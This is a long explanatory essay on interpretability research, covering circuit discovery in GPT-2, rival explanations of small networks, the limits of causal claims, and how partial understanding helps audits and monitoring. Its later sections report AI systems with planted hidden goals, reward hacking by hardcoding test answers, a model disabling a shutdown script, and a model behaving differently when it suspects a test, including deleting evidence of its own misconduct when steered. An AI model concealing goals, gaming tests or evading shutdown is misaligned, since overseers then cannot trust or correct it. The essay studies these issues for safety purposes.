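Language models are much harder to explain, because nobody has a complete list of what they do. Researchers usually pick one behaviour and look for its circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. They studied sentences that introduce two people and stop where one of them should be named again. For example, the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

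A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads that correspond to each step. Some detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to stop later heads from attending to "John". The last group, called name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

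The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head sent along a particular path with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If this greatly weakened the model's preference for "Mary", the path mattered. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, they looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. They also tested what each group of heads did. For example, the name movers could copy names in general. The name being copied was among their top five predicted words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

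The finished circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit uses 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

But the circuit explains only a small part of what the model does, even on these sentences. The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates. When they removed a head, they replaced its activation with an average over sentences with the same grammar but different names, which preserved any information about the grammar. So the circuit can explain why the model says "Mary" instead of "John", but not why it expects a name at all. On average the model gave the right name a probability of only 49%, and most of the rest must have gone to words other than the two names, which the comparison between them leaves out.

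The explanation also leaves out the layers of neurons between the attention layers. Removing any one of these layers after the first did little damage, but removing all of those together made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left it to future work to explain what these layers contribute. The circuit did well on some of their tests but failed the hardest ones, which checked whether it included everything the model uses.

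### Larger models and sparser ones

Later projects have tried either to make networks easier to explain or to find methods that work on bigger ones. In 2025, Gao's team at OpenAI took the first approach, training transformers in which almost every weight is zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they removed every part of the network that the task didn't require. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with a similar loss, and people could follow some of them from beginning to end.

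That is probably the closest anyone has come to tracing a language model as one traces a clock. But the networks are small and take far more compute to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, and the team explained only selected tasks. The circuits also fell short on causal scrubbing. People can understand a network designed to be readable and still not know what is inside the ones companies already use.

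In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model of that kind, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's layers of neurons, with about 30 million features, and used it to draw attribution graphs. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

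They reported that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graph covered a single prompt and only part of the computation behind the response. The substitute does not match the model perfectly, so each graph includes error terms for whatever the features fail to capture. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can show what information a head moved but not why it attended to one word rather than another.

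*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) makes a broader claim in its title. In psychology, a global workspace is a shared space where specialised processes make information available to one another, and the title gives that role to the representations a model can put into words. If this is right, it would describe how a whole model is organised, which an explanation of a single circuit doesn't do. It would still leave open how the specialised processes work, and whether anything important happens in representations the model can't put into words.

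No single percentage can compare these studies, because each one measures coverage differently. A circuit can contain 1% of a model's parts, account for most of its performance on one task, or apply to almost none of the text the model will handle. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The studies here don't contradict them, since researchers have explained most of a network only when it does one simple task.

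### Why some error remains

Part of the difficulty is that networks compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues found a clear case in GPT-2 small, where some attention heads don't normally copy the name to the output but start doing so when the usual name movers are removed. They called these heads backup name movers.

The spare neuron in the absolute-value network hid another neuron's effect completely, but self-repair can also be partial. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the lead that "Mary" has over "John". When an experimenter removes it, backup heads add 2, so the lead falls by only 1, and the experimenter might conclude that the name mover adds only 1. In a larger circuit, each removal can set off a different response, and the effects of removing several heads one at a time won't add up to the effect of removing them together. Path patching avoids some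 of this because it can change what a head sends directly to the output while the other heads still receive their normal input, so the backups don't compensate.

Whether the backup heads belong in an explanation depends on what the explanation is for, as with the spare neuron. Wang and colleagues included them, which is one reason their circuit has 26 heads.

GPT-2 small also has heads that work against the right answer by attending to the same name as the name movers but lowering its score. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads keep the model from being too confident, since a confident mistake raises the loss a great deal. If so, the circuit includes a way of limiting confidence that nobody would have put in a three-step algorithm. An explanation without those heads might even do the task better than the model, much as the cleaned-up arithmetic network did better than the real one.

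Some of the remaining error may also come from many small effects, like those that Gross and colleagues' proofs had to allow for. In the name task, removing one layer of neurons at a time suggested that most of the layers hardly mattered, but they mattered much more as a group.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

All this assumes that there is one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. Their first network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

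Two tiny networks show how XOR can have more than one explanation. If the inputs are A and B, the absolute-value network computes XOR when x is A − B:

ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

Its first neuron is active for "A but not B" and its second for "B but not A". Another network gives the same outputs:

ReLU(A + B) − 2 × ReLU(A + B − 1)

Here the first neuron is active if at least one input is 1, and the second is active only if both inputs are 1. This network computes "at least one, but not both", which is a different algorithm.

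A single network could contain all four neurons, average the two pairs' results, and count any output above 0.25 as a 1. If one pair is removed, outputs of 1 drop to 0.5, which still counts as a 1, so the network is still always right. Either pair would therefore pass as a perfect circuit. Two teams that each found a different pair would disagree about the algorithm, though each would have correctly described half of the network.

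Méloux and colleagues found this on a much larger scale. In their XOR network, 85 circuits each got every answer right with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations such as "and" and "or". The interpretation depends on which values count as 0 and which count as 1. For instance, a neuron that computes ReLU(A + B) outputs 0, 1 or 2, so it can be read as "or" if the threshold is 0.5 and as "and" if it is 1.5. They kept only interpretations that were consistent with the rest of the circuit, and still had an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 altogether.

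They also chose an algorithm first and then searched for places in the network where it might be. For the two algorithms from the example above, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network, including some for each, that scored perfectly under interchange interventions, the test from causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues needed very complicated maps to make any algorithm fit, but simple maps were enough to fit both algorithms to this network.

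The number of explanations rose quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons per layer from two to five, the median number of interpreted circuits grew from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. However, networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations for each function, at least up to four functions. A language model is far larger than these networks but also computes far more functions, so it isn't clear whether it would have more or fewer explanations for each one.

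Méloux and colleagues found some evidence that the problem also occurs outside logic puzzles. When they applied their search to the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that results from such small networks might not hold for language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

Some of these explanations would fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing. Suppose a team claims that only the first pair of neurons matters in the four-neuron network. Causal scrubbing would replace the second pair's activations with ones from a random input. When the right answer is 0 and the random input's answer is 1, the average is 0.5 and the network wrongly outputs 1. This happens about a quarter of the time, so the claim fails. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers should have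 to justify what they leave out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more neuron.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

Even a good experiment may support less than the conclusion that researchers draw from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, divide claims into three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses for causes in general. They illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

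| Level | Question | What a positive result would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | That the model uses them to refuse |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | That they are the only mechanism, or that the change works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, would a certain change have made it refuse? | That the same change would work on other prompts |

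Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. For example, a probe may predict refusals almost perfectly from activations that don't cause them, because an earlier layer detects something that affects both the activations and the refusals.

Joshi and colleagues think researchers often make this kind of mistake. A sparse autoencoder finds features that reconstruct activations well, and people describe them as the concepts the model uses, though a different set might reconstruct the activations just as well. A label for a feature may predict when the feature is active, but this doesn't show that the feature has any effect. Such labels can score well even on random structure. When removing a circuit damages a behaviour, people say they have found the mechanism, but the experiment shows only that removing the circuit in this way has an effect on the prompts tested.

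By this standard, the circles in the arithmetic networks are evidence of an association, and the experiments on frequencies are interventions. Neither settled how the network combines the two numbers. Wang and colleagues had strong evidence from interventions, but only for 15 sentence templates and one way of replacing activations.

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers say exactly what they want to measure, and then which explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence. They compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetic. Looking at them or weighing them won't show which, but a magnet will. Suppose that in all of a researcher's examples, the mood of a text changes whenever its topic does. The researcher can find a feature that follows both, but more analysis won't separate the two without examples in which only one changes.

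This makes non-uniqueness less of a problem. If several explanations fit, a researcher can report what they have in common and look for an experiment where they predict different results. Zhong and colleagues did such an experiment when they looked at pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the dial. But someone has to think of the rival explanation first, and nobody can list the rivals for large models the way Méloux and colleagues did for small ones.

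### What this means for the four views

Non-uniqueness weakens the demand for a complete account less than it might seem to. In the network with four neurons, both teams are wrong because they stopped too early, and a complete account would include both pairs. But the example makes it harder to treat a perfect score as a sign that an account is complete. Non-uniqueness matters even less for ARC, which wants accurate estimates from the weights and could accept two explanations that give the same estimate. If someone explained every neuron in a network that does many things, and the explanation passed the strictest tests available, people who doubt the whole project would have to take it seriously. Supporters should be more worried if several years of work on networks the size of the one that adds modulo 113 still left neurons that nobody could explain.

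Non-uniqueness matters more for the search for the right level of description. Philosophers who accept several descriptions of one network usually mean that each serves a different purpose or leaves out different details. Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of detail fixed and still found thousands of explanations. This is a serious problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who believe there is a single ideal explanation, unless a better standard would eliminate the rest. Gauderis and colleagues' measure of description length could be that standard, and the small XOR networks would be a good place to test it. If one explanation were clearly the shortest, and remained so when the network was trained again, the case for a correct level would be much stronger. The work on modular addition also suggests that explanations that conflict in their details may agree on a more abstract algorithm.

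People who want only enough understanding for a task mostly don't need to worry about whether an explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter if the explanation you have lets you predict or control the network. They cite a dispute over whether a popular method finds the pathways a model really uses or activates dormant ones, in which part of the method's defence was that it still gives useful predictions and control. But explanations that agree on one task can disagree on a later one. The Clock and the Pizza both give the right answer to all 3,481 sums modulo 59, so anyone who only wanted the sums could use either. If an engineer then shrank the network by removing dials, the Pizza would begin to fail on particular pairs of numbers and the Clock would not. A few cases like this in real models, where an explanation worked for its task and then led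 people to make a harmful change, would give pragmatists a good reason to ask for more. If the methods they chose for one generation of models kept working on the next, the case against them would be weaker.

People who would study a network as a whole see the thousands of rival circuits as confirmation that components are the wrong place to start. Their best evidence may be the work of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found a pattern shared by hundreds of networks only when they stopped looking at neurons individually. But they knew which neurons to group because earlier researchers had examined single neurons and found waves in them. Nobody has found a pattern in a language model that is as simple as a circle and explains as much. Finding one would support the whole-network view more than any number of failed circuits would.

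## Where partial understanding helps and where it misleads

An explanation can be incomplete, or be one of several competing explanations, and still be good enough for some purposes. How much people have to understand depends largely on what else would catch their mistakes. An explanation that is often wrong can still give a developer ideas about what to test, because the tests will expose the mistakes. If the developer wants to promise that a model will never do something, no such test is available, so the explanation itself has to be more reliable.

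| Purpose | What people have to know | What would expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Enough to notice something worth testing | Later experiments |
| Finding the cause of a known fault | What the fault depends on | Removing the supposed cause |
| Monitoring for a known property | A signal that goes with the property in real use | Known examples of the property |
| Changing behaviour | Something that influences the behaviour, and what else it influences | Tests after the change |
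| Predicting behaviour in new settings | How the causes of the behaviour combine | What the model then does |
| Ruling a behaviour out | Every way the model could produce it | Often nothing, until the behaviour occurs |

### Suggesting hypotheses

A source of hypotheses only has to be right often enough to justify the effort of checking them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether researchers can discover something nobody has described to them. They trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then had teams who did not know the goal look for it. Google DeepMind regards this as a proxy task for understanding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal, which was a form of reward hacking, or getting high marks in training in ways the developers did not intend.

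The result shows that people can find a goal of this kind. Four teams are too few to show which methods led to the goal, and the same people can't play the game again once they know the answer. A game with a planted goal also can't show how often investigators would report a hidden goal in a model that has none.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent questioned a model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not use the model's internals. With the best of these, a helper model wrote many openings for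 the target to continue as plain text, and the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

Five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. The same tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

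One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. With either of two tools that only prompted the model, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder's output included a useful clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code, though a better investigator might have made more use of the clue.

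Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, raise a more basic doubt. They re-examined four published cases in which researchers had used natural language autoencoders to find the cause of a behaviour. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The AI model Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The sample is small, but the result suggests asking whether someone would have thought of a hypothesis without looking inside the model. The features for familiar people and things do better on this test because researchers found them by accident.

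### Finding the cause of a known fault

When people know that something is wrong, they can test a suspected cause by removing it. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first argument, then adds the second argument, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. The model misstated this range in 26 of 30 answers, usually giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the two arguments "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The model had relied on the range suggested by the original names instead of the arithmetic.

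That explanation is enough for a programmer who wants a correct answer, although it doesn't mention weights or activations. A developer who wanted to stop misleading names from causing errors in general might need to know why the names outweigh the arithmetic inside the model.

Such experiments are also cheap. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent search a model's answers for odd behaviour and run 5 to 15 experiments on each case, at a cost of one or two dollars. Any method that looks inside a model has to be judged against this alternative.

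The agent still needs an idea about which words to change. In the experiment where Gemini disabled a shutdown script, researchers got that idea from the model's chain of thought. A chain of thought can mislead too. Nanda told Wiblin about models that compared the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, and sometimes contradicted themselves when the order of the two elements was reversed. Their reasoning looked sensible each time and never mentioned the order. The Gemini researchers avoided being misled by using new prompts to test what they had read.

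Editing a prompt works best when the cause of a model's behavior is a removable part of the prompt. If the model behaves well because the whole situation looks like a test, there may be no single phrase to remove.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved so well in tests

Anthropic had this problem in 2025 when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 honeypots, artificial scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model, reports that it misbehaved in none of these scenarios, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11%. But in more than 80% of its answers, the new model also remarked that the situation looked like a test.

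Anthropic's researchers investigated whether this suspicion was the reason for the good behaviour:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the final model with an earlier version from the same training. On the test scenarios, features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" had become much more active.
2. They collected 14 directions in activation space that might represent suspicion of a test. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four were steering vectors made from pairs of prompts, such as one sentence about a test and one about an ordinary conversation.
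3. They steered the model away from each direction in turn while it responded to the 100 scenarios.
4. For comparison, they did the same with ten autoencoder features chosen at random.

Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. With the most effective directions, it also misbehaved in 8 or 9% of scenarios. With most of the others, the rate was between 1 and 5%, or stayed at zero. The random features reduced mentions less and never led to misbehaviour, so the change probably did not come merely from disturbing the model.

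In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students and learns that a scan is about to expose this. It normally refuses to delete the files and does not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the directions, it deleted them. This suggests that the model's suspicion of a test can influence its answer even when the answer doesn't mention it. Anthropic adds that suppressing the direction may instead have impaired the model's reasoning.

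The 8% figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions, at a strength the researchers had tuned to make the effects as large as possible without making the model incoherent. The scenarios were artificial, and nobody knows how much suspicion of being tested remained, so the figure is misleading if read as the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Effects were smaller in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, it stayed at zero. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have improved in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

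The study also doesn't show that the model was scheming. Anthropic points out that noticing a test could remind a model of its ethical principles. The 14 directions might combine suspicion with something closer to ethics, though neither the prompts nor the feature labels referred to good or bad behaviour.

Google DeepMind describes the study more boldly than Anthropic's evidence supports. It says that the model was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, that the tests were measuring awareness of tests instead of alignment, and that interpretability researchers fixed the problem. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that some of the model's good behaviour in some tests depended on representations related to being tested. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that awareness of the tests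 partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

Even so, this is probably the best example of a partial explanation helping with a decision about a real model. The researchers did not know how the model recognised a test or how this affected its actions, but they knew enough to show that a perfect score did not mean what it seemed to mean. Undermining a claim that a model is safe takes much less understanding than establishing one, because a single good counterexample is enough.

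Anthropic has continued to use evidence of this kind. A later system card includes another experiment on suppressing awareness of tests, and describes how researchers monitored features to investigate cases where a model had deceived by omission. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the company withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model recognised them as tests. Karvonen and colleagues observe that in the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, Anthropic examines the models' internals to address questions whose answers nobody can check, and usually hedges its conclusions.

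### Monitoring for a known property

Detecting a property requires a signal that reliably goes with it, but often doesn't require knowing what produces either. Barez and colleagues cite sleeper agents, models that researchers train to behave badly only when a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests can miss the bad behaviour, but other researchers detected it from the models' activations.

A monitor's usefulness depends on how rare the property it detects is. Suppose a model has a million conversations a day and misbehaves in one of every 10,000, or 100 a day. A probe that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. That is too many false alarms to justify shutting down every flagged conversation. But if a slower, more accurate check can handle about 10,000 conversations a day, the probe lets it review only the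 flagged ones instead of all million.

These rates would come from examples the developers had collected, but real users may write in other languages or about other topics. Barez and colleagues warn that internal monitors can fail silently. A probe that no longer tracks the property produces no error message, so when it raises few alarms, the model appears to be behaving well.

The Sonnet 4.5 study suggests that a direction can have a causal effect on behaviour without being a good monitor of it. Anthropic took 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the features for fake or fictional content were only slightly better than chance at telling good behaviour from bad. Steering away from such features could change the final model's actions, but natural variation in the features explained little of the variation in the earlier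 version's behaviour.

### Changing behaviour

To change a behaviour, people need to find something that influences it and know what else that thing influences. The history of editing facts in neural networks shows how easily they can find something that influences a behaviour without knowing its other effects.

ROME, a method from 2022, starts by locating a fact. Researchers add noise to a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" until the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings the answer back. Finally, they change the weights of the layer with the largest effect so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Rome". The edited model seemed to have absorbed the new fact, since it also gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower.

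Nanda explained to Wiblin why this was less impressive than it looked. He compared the early layers of a model to a database. An edit could replace the old record that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris, or leave it in place and override it with stronger ones about Rome. A bug in the edited models suggests the second. If someone mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would say Rome.

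Finding where a fact is stored and finding where to change it can also be different problems, as in the unreliable edits that Vilas and colleagues criticised. Restoring a layer's activations shows that the layer can supply the answer on a damaged prompt, but not that the fact is stored only there or that other layers won't interfere with an edit. Editing has since improved, and Barez and colleagues credit newer methods with far fewer side effects. Those methods draw on a better understanding of how activations represent knowledge.

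How much developers need to understand about a model to change it depends on who might try to reverse the change. A company that wants its chatbot to flatter people less can use a steering vector that works on most inputs, check the results and adjust it. A company that publishes a model's weights, and wants to be sure they contain no knowledge of biological weapons, has a much harder job. Attackers can retrain or alter the model, and Nanda says they can fairly easily break a suppression added on top of the original knowledge. He thinks the research field of "unlearning" should be called "knowledge suppression". To actually remove the knowledge, developers would have to find every copy of it.

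### Predicting behaviour in new settings

Karvonen and colleagues turned their experiments on prompts into a test of prediction. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, such as renaming the arguments of randomNum, and estimated the probability that the change would make a large difference to the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

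None of the tools helped the agents predict behaviour better than reading the conversation alone. This held for both models tested and for AI predictors from three different companies. The agents did take notice of the tools. Sometimes the output revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, but cases where it left out what mattered or misled the agent cancelled out the benefit. The tools' output nearly always described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

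The agents could read activations but not change them. The researchers excluded steering and activation patching because they come close to running the experiment whose outcome the agent has to predict. The result therefore counts against three methods of reading activations but leaves open whether a good account of a circuit would help.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested more methods on an easier problem. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the ten facts in each prompt. They also taught some models to explain their decisions truthfully and others to give confident explanations based on the wrong facts. The rest got no training in explaining. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, and in some cases the output of one internal tool, then had to predict the model's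 other decisions.

When the models' explanations of their decisions were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the best internal methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods use gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the decision. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The researchers found that most of the tools' output reflected which facts were in the prompt, whereas the gradients reflected which of those facts affected the decision.

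Probes describe what is present in a network, but both studies suggest that this description gives little help in predicting what will happen when the network changes.

They also suggest caution about the hidden-goal game and others like it. Narrow training often leaves traces in the activations that nothing in the conversation explains. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for instance, the word may be active even though nobody has mentioned it, and an investigator can look for that. When randomNum misleads a model, the cause is in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. Tools that succeed with planted behaviours may therefore be less useful for finding the causes of natural ones.

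Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a method that requires no interpretation. They trained models on the results of thousands of such experiments, and the models became much better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect them. A different model trained on the same data did just as well, so the improvement did not appear to come from self-knowledge.

### Why ruling a behaviour out is hardest

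Suppose researchers had an explanation that correctly predicted what a large language model does on 99.9% of inputs, far better than anything they have now. It would still be wrong on one input in 1,000, and a dangerous failure that occurs on one input in 10,000 could fall entirely within those exceptions. At a million uses a day, the model would fail this way 100 times a day, and the explanation could still be 99.9% accurate.

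Testing the model's behaviour has a similar problem with rare failures, but its limits are easier to calculate. If the model fails at rate p, the chance that n random samples contain no failures is

(1 − p)^n

If a model fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is still about a 37% chance that 10,000 samples will all be clean. The chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 samples. So 30,000 clean samples give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, which at a million uses a day still allows almost 100 failures. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three million clean samples. By the same formula, the 100 clean honeypots could only have shown that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour was below about 3%, even if the model had not recognised them.

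The calculation also holds only for inputs like those in the sample. If a model misbehaves only when it is confident it isn't being tested, or when a prompt contains a particular phrase, three million ordinary tests may never trigger the failure. Developers can sample real use instead, but then they find failures after the harm has started.

An explanation could greatly reduce the testing needed if researchers knew where it applied. Suppose they could recognise the one input in 1,000 that it doesn't cover, and had a guarantee that the model was safe on all the others. A failure on one input in 10,000 would then occur on one in ten of the uncovered inputs, so 29 clean samples of those would give the same 95% confidence as 30,000 clean samples of all inputs. But the guarantee is the hard part, and the compact proofs that could supply one exist only for very small networks.

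Without a guarantee, researchers can search a model for signs of the behaviour and report that they found none. Barez and colleagues describe a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%, so they would have the team specify which components it examined and report that it found no such circuit among them. Wiblin made the point to Nanda that even if people understood 90% of what happens in a model, which is probably much more than they ever will, deception could be in the remaining 10%, or in the last 1%. The same problem arises when researchers study a sparse autoencoder or another readable substitute for the model, because the substitute could lack a mechanism that the model has.

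### Plausible explanations and false confidence

An obvious gap in an explanation does limited harm, because people know to be careful about it. A plausible story that seems to fill the gap can be worse than no explanation.

*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately built a model with a misleading explanation. The model made its decisions using a sensitive attribute such as race, but it was designed so that SHAP, a popular method for estimating which inputs matter, would attribute those decisions to a more innocuous one, such as age. An auditor who relied on SHAP would have concluded that the model was fair.

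A tool can also mislead when nobody intends it to. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, one tool steered the model along a direction that was supposed to represent honesty, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time following these false leads. A person reading one of the conversations might have thought the tool was working well, since the model was confessing.

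Repairs can create false confidence too. Researchers might remove a circuit for deceptive behaviour, see the behaviour disappear in their tests and report the problem solved. Another pathway could later take over, like the spare neuron in the absolute-value network. Barez and colleagues count this among existing risks.

One remedy is to test each tool on questions with known answers before using it on questions without them. Karvonen and colleagues defend their own experiments on these grounds. If a tool can't predict the effect of renaming an argument, which anyone can check by renaming it, the tool is harder to trust when someone uses it to decide whether a model silently recognised a test. The known cases also have to be varied. A developer who tried internal tools only on the easiest models in Sheshadri and colleagues' collection would have thought the tools helped, although they made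 the audit worse on harder models.

### Combining imperfect safeguards

Nanda thinks people should not expect any one method to guarantee that a model is safe. In the interview with Wiblin, he argues for a portfolio of methods and says that detecting deceptive AI, even with only medium reliability, would still be very helpful. Wiblin compares the portfolio to layers of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but if the holes are in different places, something that gets through one slice will probably hit the next.

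If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous failures, and whether one misses a failure has nothing to do with whether the others do, then only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

gets past them all. A model that would otherwise cause 100 failures a day would cause one every ten days. If all three safeguards miss the same failures, though, 10 a day still get through, and the second and third safeguards have achieved nothing. Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. If a second safeguard misses 80% of what the first one missed, together they let through 8%, which is hardly better than the first alone.

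A model's awareness of being tested could easily make several safeguards fail together. A model that recognises a test might behave well, write innocent reasoning and produce unremarkable activations, all for the same reason. Developers who checked all three during the test might therefore have only one piece of evidence that the model was safe, not three. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, researchers used the model's internals to check whether the behavioural test was misleading, which is more valuable than a separate score that happens to agree with the test result.

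Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using safeguards that work in different ways and testing them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work. Developers can also plant known faults in a model and count how many get past every safeguard, which directly measures how often the safeguards all miss the same fault. They can do this only for faults they know how to plant, so they have to guess that rate for kinds of failure nobody has imagined.
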